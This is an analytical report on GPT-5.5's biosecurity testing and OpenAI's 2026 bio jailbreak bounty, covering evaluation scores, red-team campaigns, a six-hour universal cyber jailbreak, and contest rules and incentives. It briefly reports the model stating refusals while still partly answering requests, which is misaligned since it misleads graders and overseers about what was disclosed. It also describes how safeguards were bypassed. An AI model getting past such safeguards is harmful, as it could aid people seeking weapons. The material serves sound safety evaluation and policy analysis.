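The biochemistry test covers general skills that OpenAI considers correlated with biological risk but not a direct contribution to it. OpenAI decided beforehand that a rise of 30 percentage points over the previous model would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 rose by 1.35 points. The threshold is very loose. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 31%, so GPT-5.5 would have needed 61% to reach it, and two models in a row could each gain 25 points without triggering an investigation.

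In the protein test, OpenAI gives the model five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, along with predicted structures, a computer and a web browser. All five proteins scored well in software, but only one worked in the laboratory, and finding it takes expert knowledge that the software doesn't include. Biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so OpenAI expects a real change in capability only when a model succeeds at each step fairly often. It set the threshold at 50% for that reason.

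GPT-5.5 scored a strangely low 0.4%, down from 3.46% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The metric is "pass@4", which usually means that a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. Under that definition, a program that named one of the five proteins at random each time would solve 59% of the problems (1 − 0.8^4), which is above OpenAI's threshold. But OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one protein worked, so GPT-5.5 probably named several, or none, on most problems. It clearly failed the task as OpenAI set it, but the score may reflect a wrong assumption about the number of working proteins as much as a lack of biochemical knowledge. It would therefore be risky to rely heavily on the score as proof that GPT-5.5 can't help an expert.

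The DNA test is easier to interpret. OpenAI gave the model random stretches of DNA and asked it to redesign them to attach strongly to 11 well-known proteins that control genes, with 50 prompts for each protein. Separate prediction models compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a simple program that anyone can download for free. GPT-5.5's designs scored better about one time in seven, so an expert who wanted such a sequence would do better with Ledidi.

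An expert could also ask a language model to plan a project, choose the right programs and run them. OpenAI's two design tests barely cover this, but SecureBio examined it directly.

### SecureBio's assessment

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, called checkpoints, from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for that week, so the results cover the model and its refusal training, without the two-tier monitor that would run after launch.

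SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four written tests. On each, it outscored every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions, both in their own specialty.

| SecureBio test | Subject | Score | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | 0% |
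| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of especially high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert on the virology test, though earlier OpenAI models had already done so on the other three tests. This does not mean that the model knows more virology than any virologist, because the experts often answered only part of a test and may have been working outside their specialties.

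GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions about high-concern pathogens, while the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused almost none, probably because its filters were off. SecureBio gives this explanation for BioTIER, a separate test of refusals in which GPT-5.5 also declined fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4. The older model's figure included the filters, so the comparison doesn't clearly show how GPT-5.5 would behave in use. If the filters also explain the difference here, OpenAI relies on them for much of its protection on technical questions, and an attacker who got past them would meet few refusals from the model itself.

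In two further tests, the model worked as an agent, using software over many steps. On a set of laboratory-related tasks, it did better than the median human expert and at least as well as GPT-5.4, but set no records. On a protein-design project, it did about as well as other leading models when it complied, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

In some of those refusals, the model said it could not help and suggested a safer alternative, but then answered part of the original request. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned some credit. SecureBio saw the same behavior in its other agent test and in conversation. A grader who judges jailbreaks only by looking for the words of a refusal would therefore mark some answers as safe even though they were useful to an attacker.

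Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours in total talking with the two checkpoints. All three have doctorates, and together they have 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience. They found that the model usually recognized dangerous requests and shifted to general discussion, withholding practical detail. Its refusals sometimes weakened when they reworded a request.

The scientists thought this behavior would limit the help available to a novice, who needs the practical detail. An experienced person needs it less, and might gain more from a model that points out where a research project is likely to get stuck. The scientists were impressed by the model's planning. In one conversation, the later checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in a study not yet published. But it misread some published papers and defended one false conclusion until a tester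 pointed out the error.

This differs from the picture in OpenAI's design tests, where GPT-5.5 scored close to zero. Both can be true, because a model can be bad at predicting which protein will work and still give good advice on what to try next. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", using "critical" in its ordinary sense and not to assign OpenAI's Critical rating.

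OpenAI has published two versions of what SecureBio concluded about the safeguards. The April 23 card said the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than OpenAI's previous leading model against giving out actionable and dual-use knowledge. A later version of the card instead said that the checkpoints regularly steered dual-use questions toward safer answers, which was "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI's note about the update mentions only new information on API safeguards, not this change. The later version is preferable because SecureBio's own report uses the same wording. By that account, GPT-5.5 itself was about as cautious as earlier models.

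Both versions include the most important limitation for the bounty. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, so it was unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

The checkpoints also differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. The difference may have affected the scores. The next model's score in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* implies that GPT-5.5 got about 59% on World Class Bio, some six points above the April checkpoint. A change in how SecureBio ran the test could also explain the increase.

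Safeguards can also change after a launch, so a test from April may not describe later ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by experts, of which a well-protected public model should refuse 398 and answer 144. Over the three months in which SecureBio finished the work, GPT-5.5 Pro began refusing fewer of the dangerous prompts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more. SecureBio takes such shifts as evidence that companies adjust the software around their models. Its summary gives no figure for GPT-5.5 Pro's drop, and a lower refusal rate on plain questions does not necessarily mean that jailbreaks became easier.

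### The US government's comparison with GPT-5

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also tested GPT-5.5 before launch. According to OpenAI, CAISI received a version close to the final model and another that refused less. With other government partners, it examined whether the models could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It did not find "a broad increase" in these capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

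Comparing models with few or no refusals is sensible, because otherwise a more cautious model looks less capable. The result suggests that eight months of progress had not greatly changed what an expert could get out of an OpenAI model. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI gives no scores or description of the scenarios, and the finding doesn't rule out increases in particular areas. A version with reduced refusals may also still refuse some requests that a helpful-only model would answer, which would make GPT-5.5 look less capable than it is.

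The comparison also can't show that GPT-5.5 deserved a lower rating, since OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High too. CAISI was measuring capability, and OpenAI does not report that CAISI attacked the biological safeguards.

### OpenAI's tests of the biological safeguards

OpenAI tested the safeguards by running campaigns in which expert red-teamers tried to get the model to answer prompts about biological misuse. It graded the answers against rubrics. OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and rubrics, and experts developed other rubrics matched to OpenAI's own list of biological risks.

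OpenAI reports that the experts could, with sustained effort, make the model itself fail, so its refusal training alone was not enough. It also reports that the safety reasoner identified the "relevant high-priority jailbreaks" and that, in the launched configuration, the safeguards together blocked every severe jailbreak that the campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified.

This is the same pattern as with GPT-5. But the account is only four short paragraphs long and omits nearly everything a reader would need to judge how hard the test was. OpenAI does not give the number of testers, the hours they worked, the attempts they made or the jailbreaks they found. It also does not say whether any of the jailbreaks were universal, or what made one "relevant" or "high-priority". For GPT-5, it had published the number of experts, their hours and their reports. For GPT-5.6, it at least reported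 using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

The missing counts matter because a perfect record on a handful of cases is weak evidence. If the jailbreaks were a random sample of those an attacker might use, and the safeguards blocked 10 out of 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If they blocked 300 out of 300, it could be no higher than about 1%. Readers of the card can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

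Even the larger number would be too reassuring, because the jailbreaks found in a campaign are only the ones that a particular group thought of. OpenAI may also have adjusted the safeguards after seeing those jailbreaks, in which case blocking them in the final configuration shows only that the fixes worked. The company says it made such adjustments for cybersecurity, where later configurations better resisted jailbreaks that testers had already used, but it does not say whether it did the same for biology.

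As with the 2025 contests, OpenAI also gives no figure for how much ordinary biology the safeguards blocked.

### The UK institute's six-hour jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. Expert red-teamers needed six hours to develop it.

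OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same account of the jailbreak and the unverified fix. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that the jailbreak worked on every request on OpenAI's list.

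This matters for biology because the cyber monitor has the same two-tier design as the biological one, and both are applied to the same model. OpenAI also gave almost identical assurances about its own red-teaming in the two areas, saying that the launch configuration blocked all verified severe jailbreaks from those campaigns. It could truthfully say this about the cyber safeguards even though another team had broken them in six hours while testing an earlier configuration. The matching statement about biology therefore doesn't show that an outside team would have needed much longer.

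However, the six-hour figure does not carry over directly to biology. The two monitors check answers against different lists of threats, and OpenAI has to draw the line between allowed and blocked answers differently for each subject. Security professionals attack their own systems every day, so OpenAI permits much cyber work that an attacker could also use. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so the most dangerous biology requests should be easier to tell from normal ones. But much of ordinary virology is dual-use, so this advantage is smaller for requests that fall between the two.

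Past testing suggests that biological safeguards are often stronger than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute eventually got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Because the effort varies so much between subjects and models, six hours to get past cyber safeguards could correspond to one hour or several weeks for biological ones.

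GPT-5.5's greater ability is no reason to expect greater resistance to jailbreaks either. Davies found that capability test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to jailbreak, and attributed the improvement in safeguards to engineering work. GPT-5.5's resistance depended more on how much of that work OpenAI had put into the biological monitor since GPT-5, and the card gives almost no information about this.

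The best guess at launch was therefore that a universal jailbreak for biology existed, and that skilled people would need hours or days to find it. That guess was based on evidence from other models and another subject. OpenAI does not report that any outside organization attacked GPT-5.5's complete biological safeguards before launch, with the trained model and the monitor both running. It left that to the bounty's entrants, who would test whether a single prompt could get past both layers in the released model on a series of dangerous questions.

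## April 2026: what counted as a win

OpenAI opened applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty on April 23, 2026, the day it released the model, and accepted them through June 22. Entrants could attack the model from April 28 to July 27. Some news reports treated these overlapping periods as one, but heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* and VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) distinguish between them.

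Those two reports are useful because OpenAI has since replaced its April announcement. The same web address now shows a July 9 text about the standing program. In it, OpenAI confirms that testing on the original terms would end on July 27, but does not repeat the start date or the full rules. The application page still has the rules but no testing dates.

Testing lasted 13 weeks, but OpenAI admitted people in groups as applications came in. Anyone who applied on the last day had at most five weeks to test, and somebody else might already have won by then. In 2025, OpenAI had closed applications by the day testing began.

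To win, an entrant had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat "without prompting moderation", according to OpenAI's application page. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop was in scope. Each of these requirements makes the result more precise and excludes some way of misusing the model.

### Codex Desktop only

Only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, counted for the bounty. Codex writes and tests software, and can also operate a computer by clicking, typing and moving between programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), subscribers could use the model in both Codex and ChatGPT from launch day, and developers could use it through the API a day later.

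OpenAI has not published a reason for this limit. The 2025 GPT-5 contest named only a model, so a jailbreak in any product might have qualified. Under the 2026 rules, a prompt that worked in ChatGPT but failed in Codex would win nothing, even though ChatGPT has far more users.

A result from Codex probably carries over in part to other products. The model is the same, so its refusal training should behave similarly, but the software around it can differ. OpenAI initially held back the API release, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards", which a contest in Codex does not test. The API is also where OpenAI has the most trouble enforcing its rules against individuals.

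The limit also excluded GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offered only in ChatGPT at launch. Pro had outscored the ordinary model on TroubleshootingBench, which tests how well models fix failed experiments.

The contest also made little use of Codex's ability to control programs. Entrants won by getting the model to answer questions. They did not have to get it to carry out a harmful task with those programs, which is arguably the larger worry with an agent.

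### One prompt from a clean chat

A clean chat contains no earlier messages. If a prompt works from a clean chat, its finder can give it to someone with no jailbreaking skill, who only has to paste it in. A universal jailbreak is much worse than a narrow one because it can be shared this way, and the clean-chat requirement is a direct test of this.

The bounty leaves out attacks that develop over a conversation, which OpenAI does include in its own testing. Shortly before GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI replaced its old jailbreak benchmark with a harder one in which the attacker can probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over many turns. OpenAI describes the new scenarios as realistic, and they are closer to its hypothesis about biological misuse, in which an attacker needs tailored troubleshooting for weeks. Under that hypothesis, someone who could reliably get past the model's safeguards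 in 40 messages would be a serious threat, but they still could not win the bounty.

The rule also doesn't cover using several prompts together. Both 2025 contests offered $10,000 for this, but the GPT-5.5 rules mention only possible smaller awards for partial wins. Focusing on a single prompt makes sense if reuse is the main danger, since five narrow jailbreaks don't help an attacker with a sixth question. But a team that can produce a new narrow jailbreak every hour hardly needs a universal one.

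On the application page, OpenAI asks for one "prompt", but in the system card it describes solving a series of challenges with a single "jailbreak strategy". The second requirement is looser, because an entrant with a strategy could presumably reword the prompt to suit each question. Cunningham and colleagues, who tested Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, also asked for strategies, by which they meant prompting techniques that work across all the target questions.

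The difference could decide who wins. The universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 had to be reworked between questions, so it would have met the system card's description but probably not the application page's. The application page is the better guide because it sets out the contest's terms, while the system card only summarizes the program. Entrants may have received fuller rules after signing the NDA.

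Even the stricter wording could mean either that an entrant must get all five answers in one chat or that they may use the same prompt in a new chat for each question. In a single chat, one refusal or block could spoil everything that follows, which separate chats would avoid. OpenAI's public pages don't make clear which it meant.

### Five answers and no moderation

All five questions concerned biosafety. The 2025 contests covered both biology and chemistry, so OpenAI seems to have dropped chemical weapons from the 2026 contest, which fits its view that a biological attack could do more harm. The 2026 results therefore do not measure how well the safeguards work for chemistry.

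The prompt had to "successfully answer" the questions, but OpenAI has not published what success required. A grader could require a complete laboratory procedure or accept a few correct details. SecureBio had seen GPT-5.5 state a refusal and then answer part of the request, so some answers were bound to fall between those two standards.

OpenAI also chose to require answers to all five questions for a full win. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions, had a language model grade the answers against rubrics, and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. By the same proportion, four out of five on OpenAI's list would be a high-risk finding. OpenAI counted that score as a partial win, with any award at its discretion. An all-or-nothing rule is a simple and fair way to award a prize, but it is too strict for judging danger, since a prompt that worked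 four times in five would still be useful to an attacker.

OpenAI does not state how often the prompt had to work, although the system card describes the biology contest's aim as finding out whether a "reproducible" universal jailbreak exists. A language model can answer a question on one attempt and refuse the same question on the next. For its public safety bounty, by contrast, OpenAI (2026) accepts certain attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they succeed at least 50% of the time.

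The last clause, about moderation, carried over from the GPT-5 contest. heise and VPNCentral both take it to mean that the prompt must not trigger moderation. The topic classifier flags anything about biology, so if every flag counted, nearly any answer to a biosafety question would disqualify the prompt. OpenAI more likely means a block by the safety reasoner.

On that reading, a jailbreak had to beat both the model and the monitor to win. OpenAI's own campaigns had left no known jailbreak of that kind still working at launch. OpenAI would still want to know about a jailbreak that beat the model but not the monitor, because only the monitor would then be preventing a harmful answer.

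The contest could not test account enforcement, because OpenAI had vetted the entrants and invited them to attack. Their attempts provide little evidence of how soon the company would notice and ban a stranger who did the same.

### From ten questions to five

Halving the number of questions looks like a large concession. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each question answered, independently of the others, its chance of clearing all of them is about 33% for five questions (0.8^5) and about 11% for ten (0.8^10). The prompt is about three times as likely to succeed with five questions as with ten.

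The gap depends heavily on how good the prompt is:

| Chance of success on each question | Chance of clearing five | Chance of clearing ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% |

A mediocre prompt gains most from the shorter list, in relative terms. For an excellent one, the number of questions matters much less.

Real questions are not independent, however, because the entrant uses the same prompt against the same model and monitor every time. A prompt that gets one dangerous answer past the safety reasoner has probably exploited a weakness that will help with the next question too. In the extreme case, the prompt works on every question or none, so an 80% chance of clearing one question is also an 80% chance of clearing five or ten, and shortening the list makes no difference. The actual effect of shortening the list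 is presumably somewhere between no difference and the threefold gap.

Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose a prompt has a 95% chance of succeeding on each of four questions and a 20% chance on a fifth. The average is still 80%, but the chance of clearing all five is about 16% (0.95^4 × 0.2), half of what it would be if each question had an 80% chance. Clearing ten questions at 90% each would be more likely, at 35%. Anthropic's 2024 bounty showed that large differences in difficulty do occur.

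Retries can matter as much as the number of questions. Suppose an entrant may submit the same prompt repeatedly, and the results vary at random. If the prompt has an 80% chance of succeeding on each question, it has a 33% chance of clearing five questions in one run, and about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. With ten questions, four runs give a 36% chance, slightly better than one run with five questions. OpenAI has not published a limit on attempts for any of its biology contests.

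OpenAI has not explained why it changed the number, and the model, the monitor and the questions changed as well. For all these reasons, the new number does not show that the 2026 contest was easier than those of 2025, let alone three times easier.

### What a contest without a winner would show

Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, because the drug may be safe or the trial may have been too small to reveal the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, gives the rule of three. If an event occurs in none of *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 3/*n*.

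If 100 independent random attempts at a jailbreak all fail, the true success rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, and at a higher rate it would be even smaller. With 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is 0.3%.

An attacker who keeps trying at a 3% success rate has an even chance of at least one success in 23 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. So even after 100 failures in a row, an attacker could still be very likely to succeed in the next 100. Only many more failures would be reassuring about a persistent attacker, unless account enforcement stops them early.

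The calculation also wrongly assumes that attempts resemble random draws. Entrants read the model's replies, drop what fails and build on what nearly works, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. OpenAI may learn less from a thousand careless attempts than from ten by a good red-teamer. Counting people might be better. If 20 skilled entrants had each worked for 50 hours, the average for winners of Anthropic's public challenge, and all had failed, the share of such people who could succeed might still be as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

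OpenAI has not published the number of attempts for the GPT-5.5 bounty, so outsiders cannot apply even the crude version of the rule. Counting attempts takes some care. In Anthropic's program, Cunningham and colleagues counted a participant's queries only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people who might be using the free access for something else. They also asked participants to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. For the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues checked their estimate of hours by surveying active participants. They paid $50 per response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported.

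The medical guide also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm. For a jailbreak contest, that depends on the winning condition. Entrants might have found jailbreaks that took ten messages, worked only in ChatGPT, or got answers to only four of the five questions, and the contest would still have had no winner. OpenAI may also have adjusted the safeguards during the 13 weeks, as companies often do with a live product, so a prompt that nearly worked in May may have been useless by July.

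The absence of a winner is stronger evidence that no jailbreak existed if the contest was likely to find one. Suppose someone was 90% sure at launch that a prompt meeting OpenAI's conditions existed. If the entrants had a 50% chance of finding it and did not, that person should still be about 82% sure. If they had a 95% chance, the figure drops to 31%. These inputs are invented, but they show why participation figures matter. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had eventually got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. If several teams that good failed for 13 weeks, that would be strong evidence, whereas failure by a few busy academics trying on weekends would be weak evidence.

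### What a win would show

A winning prompt would prove that the model's two main layers of defense had failed together in a product that subscribers use every day. Neither SecureBio's nor OpenAI's published tests had established that.

A prompt that cleared all five questions would be less certain to be universal than one that cleared the earlier ten, even if the two lists were equally hard to clear. The July 9 text calls the test a "predefined" challenge, so the questions were fixed in advance. If a prompt succeeds on five questions chosen at random from everything OpenAI prohibits in biology, its true success rate across that range could still be as low as 55% (0.05^(1/5), again at 95% confidence). Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%.

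The true figure could be lower still, because entrants could presumably refine their prompts against the same five questions OpenAI judged them on, and a prompt tuned to those questions may not work on others. OpenAI could check for this by running a winning prompt on questions the entrant had not seen, but it has not said whether it planned to.

A win would also not contradict OpenAI's safety case, which allows that universal jailbreaks exist and depends on their being hard to find and quick to fix. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal from the date of a win. A prompt found on April 29 would suggest that OpenAI had overestimated its safeguards, while one found in late July, after thousands of hours of work by skilled testers, would roughly match its prediction.

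Causing real-world harm would take more than a win. A jailbreak gives an attacker access to the model's answers, which are often wrong. GPT-5.5 correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in TroubleshootingBench, which are deliberately hard but resemble the problems a novice would run into. In the contest, a grader decides whether an answer is good enough. Someone working alone would have to find out in the laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste weeks. That person would also need equipment and materials, and would have to return to the model repeatedly without being noticed.

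Still, a win could understate the danger in some respects. Real attackers do not have to start from a clean chat, use one prompt or stay in Codex, and they can combine a jailbreak with textbooks, other models and their own training. A test that rewards dangerous answers to five set questions may also fail to measure help with planning, which SecureBio's scientists thought might matter more to an experienced person.

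The harm would also depend on who else had the prompt. If only the winner and OpenAI knew it, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before anyone else found it, the public would be safer than if nobody had won and the weakness had remained. If the prompt leaked before the fix, or the fix blocked only the reported wording, people with no talent for jailbreaking could use the prompt or a reworded version of it. Judging by the contest's terms, OpenAI seems to have chosen the entrants and bound them to secrecy partly to limit this risk.

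## April to July 2026: who could enter, what they were paid and what they may publish

For the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI invited people from a list of biological red-teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosafety. Applicants it did not accept in April could still get in later without reapplying. Everyone who joined had to sign an NDA.

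OpenAI announced the program publicly and anyone could apply, but nobody could compete without the company's approval. The GPT-5.5 system card calls the program public, but "private", the word OpenAI had used for its 2025 biology contests, describes it better.

### Why OpenAI chose the entrants

OpenAI bans accounts that seem to be seeking help with a biological threat. If anyone could enter the contest, anyone could claim to be competing, and OpenAI's reviewers would have to tell contestants from real attackers when their conversations look very similar. A list of entrants lets OpenAI continue to treat the same behavior from any other account as suspicious.

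A successful entrant ends up with a working jailbreak and five answers that OpenAI considers dangerous, so the company has good reason to know who entrants are beforehand.

Open bounties also attract junk reports. GitHub, which hosts software code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). Junk would probably take more work to sort in biology, because someone qualified has to read a long technical answer and decide whether it would help an attacker. But GitHub kept a public scheme, so its experience supports filtering reports more than shutting strangers out.

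### The people a vetted list leaves out

Selecting people by experience favors those with a track record, which some of the best jailbreakers may lack. Anthropic's 405 invited testers found no universal jailbreak in 2024, while participants in its 2025 open challenge found one within a week. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the 2024 classifiers were much stricter.

A large group of mediocre attackers can also be a harder test than a small group of good ones. Suppose OpenAI admits 50 experts who each have an independent 3% chance of finding a winning prompt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78% (1 − 0.97^50). If it instead admits 1,000 people with a 0.5% chance each, that chance rises to over 99%. These numbers are invented, and entrants who try the same ideas are not independent. Real attackers also do not have to pass a selection process.

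OpenAI's control over selection also raises a worry about favoritism. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that admission to AI companies' research programs can depend on personal connections, and that applicants without them may never get a reply. They had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, a sample they acknowledged was skewed, and it predates OpenAI's biology contests. Still, a company that picks its own testers has a conflict of interest even if it picks them well, and OpenAI's public terms include no detailed selection criteria and no way to appeal.

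Applicants OpenAI rejected also had little reason to report a biological jailbreak to the company, because its public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a jailbreak rarely has such a fix. A rejected applicant who found one could report it without being paid, post it online or look for another buyer.

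*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a way for people without credentials to qualify. They would test their strategies in an environment with no sensitive information, so they would not need to sign an NDA, and a language model could grade the attempts to save staff time. OpenAI could then admit whoever did well. Skill at getting past a harmless test system may not carry over fully to the biological monitor, but it is arguably better evidence of ability than a job title.

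Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, government bodies or nonprofits choose the testers. Each organization would approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. Meta already shares some social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could undermine the arrangement by picking only a few friendly partners.

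Some vetting seems clearly right for biology, since a mistake could put a working jailbreak in the wrong hands. But OpenAI does not need to do all of it. A biosecurity institute could check applicants' backgrounds at least as well, and OpenAI's critics might trust the institute's choices more.

### The value of a $25,000 prize

Only the first full win was sure to earn anything, because awards for partial wins were at OpenAI's discretion.

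The $25,000 prize is poor pay for almost anyone who doesn't expect to win. Suppose an entrant has a 5% chance of winning and expects to work for 60 hours. The expected reward is $1,250 (0.05 × $25,000), or about $21 an hour, and 19 in 20 such entrants would get nothing from the main prize. Someone certain to win in 50 hours would earn $500 an hour, close to the $520 Anthropic calculated for a skilled red-teamer in its own bounty.

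The 5% is the chance of winning, which can be much lower than the chance of finding a jailbreak. Suppose 20 equally skilled entrants each have a 30% chance of finding a qualifying prompt during the contest. At least one of them almost certainly will (1 − 0.7^20 is 99.9%), but each has a 5% chance of being first. If OpenAI paid everyone who found a different qualifying prompt, the expected pay for 60 hours of work would be $125 an hour. The rule therefore reduces expected pay most when OpenAI has recruited many skilled entrants.

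OpenAI's rule limits its promised payout to $25,000, rewards speed, and avoids paying 20 people for rewording one discovery. Software bounties also commonly pay only the first person to report a given bug.

OpenAI's security bounty pays for each new bug that qualifies, and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, a second universal jailbreak exploiting a completely different weakness would not be guaranteed a reward, although OpenAI would need to fix it just as urgently. Anthropic's earlier bounties offered a reward for each new universal jailbreak.

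Discretionary partial awards can also discourage early reporting. An entrant whose prompt clears four questions can report it at once and hope for a payment, or keep it and work on the fifth. If the entrant reports it, OpenAI may patch the weakness, which would ruin the entrant's chance at the $25,000. A fixed payment for four questions would make early reporting more attractive. Discretion lets OpenAI refuse to pay for answers that pass on a technicality, as many did in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, but OpenAI could publish a minimum award for each number of questions cleared and still have a rule against such answers.

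If OpenAI thought in April that a win was unlikely, it could have offered a much larger prize at little expected cost. With a 10% chance of a winner, for example, a $250,000 prize would cost $25,000 on average. A larger prize would presumably have drawn more skilled people and made a contest without a winner more informative. It would also have drawn more applications to vet and given entrants more reason to cheat. OpenAI doubled the reward in July, so it evidently decided it could pay more.

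OpenAI also hires experts for its own red-teaming, so the bounty was an extra search and did not have to pay a professional wage. Some people enter to reduce the risk, and others may hope for paid work later. But security researchers and academics build careers by publishing what they find, and the NDA removes that reward, so for many entrants $21 an hour would have been most of what they got.

### OpenAI's other bounties

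OpenAI runs two public bounties in addition to the biology program. The security bounty covers conventional flaws in its software, and the Safety Bug Bounty covers misuse of its AI agents and similar problems.

| Program | Who can enter | What earns the top payment | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 bounty | Vetted people under NDA | The first prompt to clear all five questions | $25,000 |
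| Safety Bug Bounty | The public | A serious safety flaw, for instance in an AI agent | $7,500 |
| Security bounty | The public | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000 in April 2026; $172,000 with bonuses from November |

The $7,500 figure comes from Tom Quinn, a technology reporter, but actual payments have been much smaller. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, written after the GPT-5.5 bounty opened, found that the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports and had paid an average of $250 over the previous three months, which was also the program's minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

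OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for security reports in 2023 and raised the limit to $100,000 with *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). In November 2026 it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). It also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up payments from the previous 30 days.

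The biology prize was better than the $172,000 figure makes it look. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT or Codex pays a base of up to $30,000 under the new rates, and before November it probably paid much less. So in April, a universal biological jailbreak was worth more to its finder than most critical security flaws, though far less than an exceptional one.

OpenAI's classification of a flaw can affect the reward as much as the flaw's seriousness does. SecurityWeek noted in *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* that the company may move a report between its two public programs. In spring 2026, the maximum reward in one was more than 13 times the maximum in the other.

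### Why a jailbreak is hard to price

When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it offered no reward for model safety problems and asked people to report them through a separate form. It argued that such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The biology contests are an exception to that policy.

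A company that pays for a report of a security flaw can usually fix the flaw. OpenAI pays extra for reports that reliably demonstrate the attack, because they isolate the bug and show when it can be exploited. A jailbreak prompt also demonstrates a failure, but it doesn't isolate a bug that OpenAI can simply fix.

The harm from a biological jailbreak is also much harder to estimate than the harm from a security flaw. If a flaw exposes customers' records, the company can count the records and compare the case with past breaches. A biological jailbreak leads to severe harm only if someone also has the intent, skill and materials for an attack, and succeeds. Suppose such an attack would cause $200 billion in damage. If leaving a jailbreak unfixed raises the probability of an attack by one in a million, finding it is worth $200,000 to the public. If the increase is one in 100 million, finding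 it is worth $2,000. Nobody currently knows which estimate is closer, so the calculation supports almost any prize from the Safety Bug Bounty's range to well beyond the security bounty's.

It would be more practical to base the reward on the work involved. OpenAI could estimate how many hours it takes to find a qualifying jailbreak, pay enough to attract people who can find one, and raise the amount when the search gets harder. It would need a record of hours and attempts, which it could collect from entrants, but it would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

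### What the NDA covers

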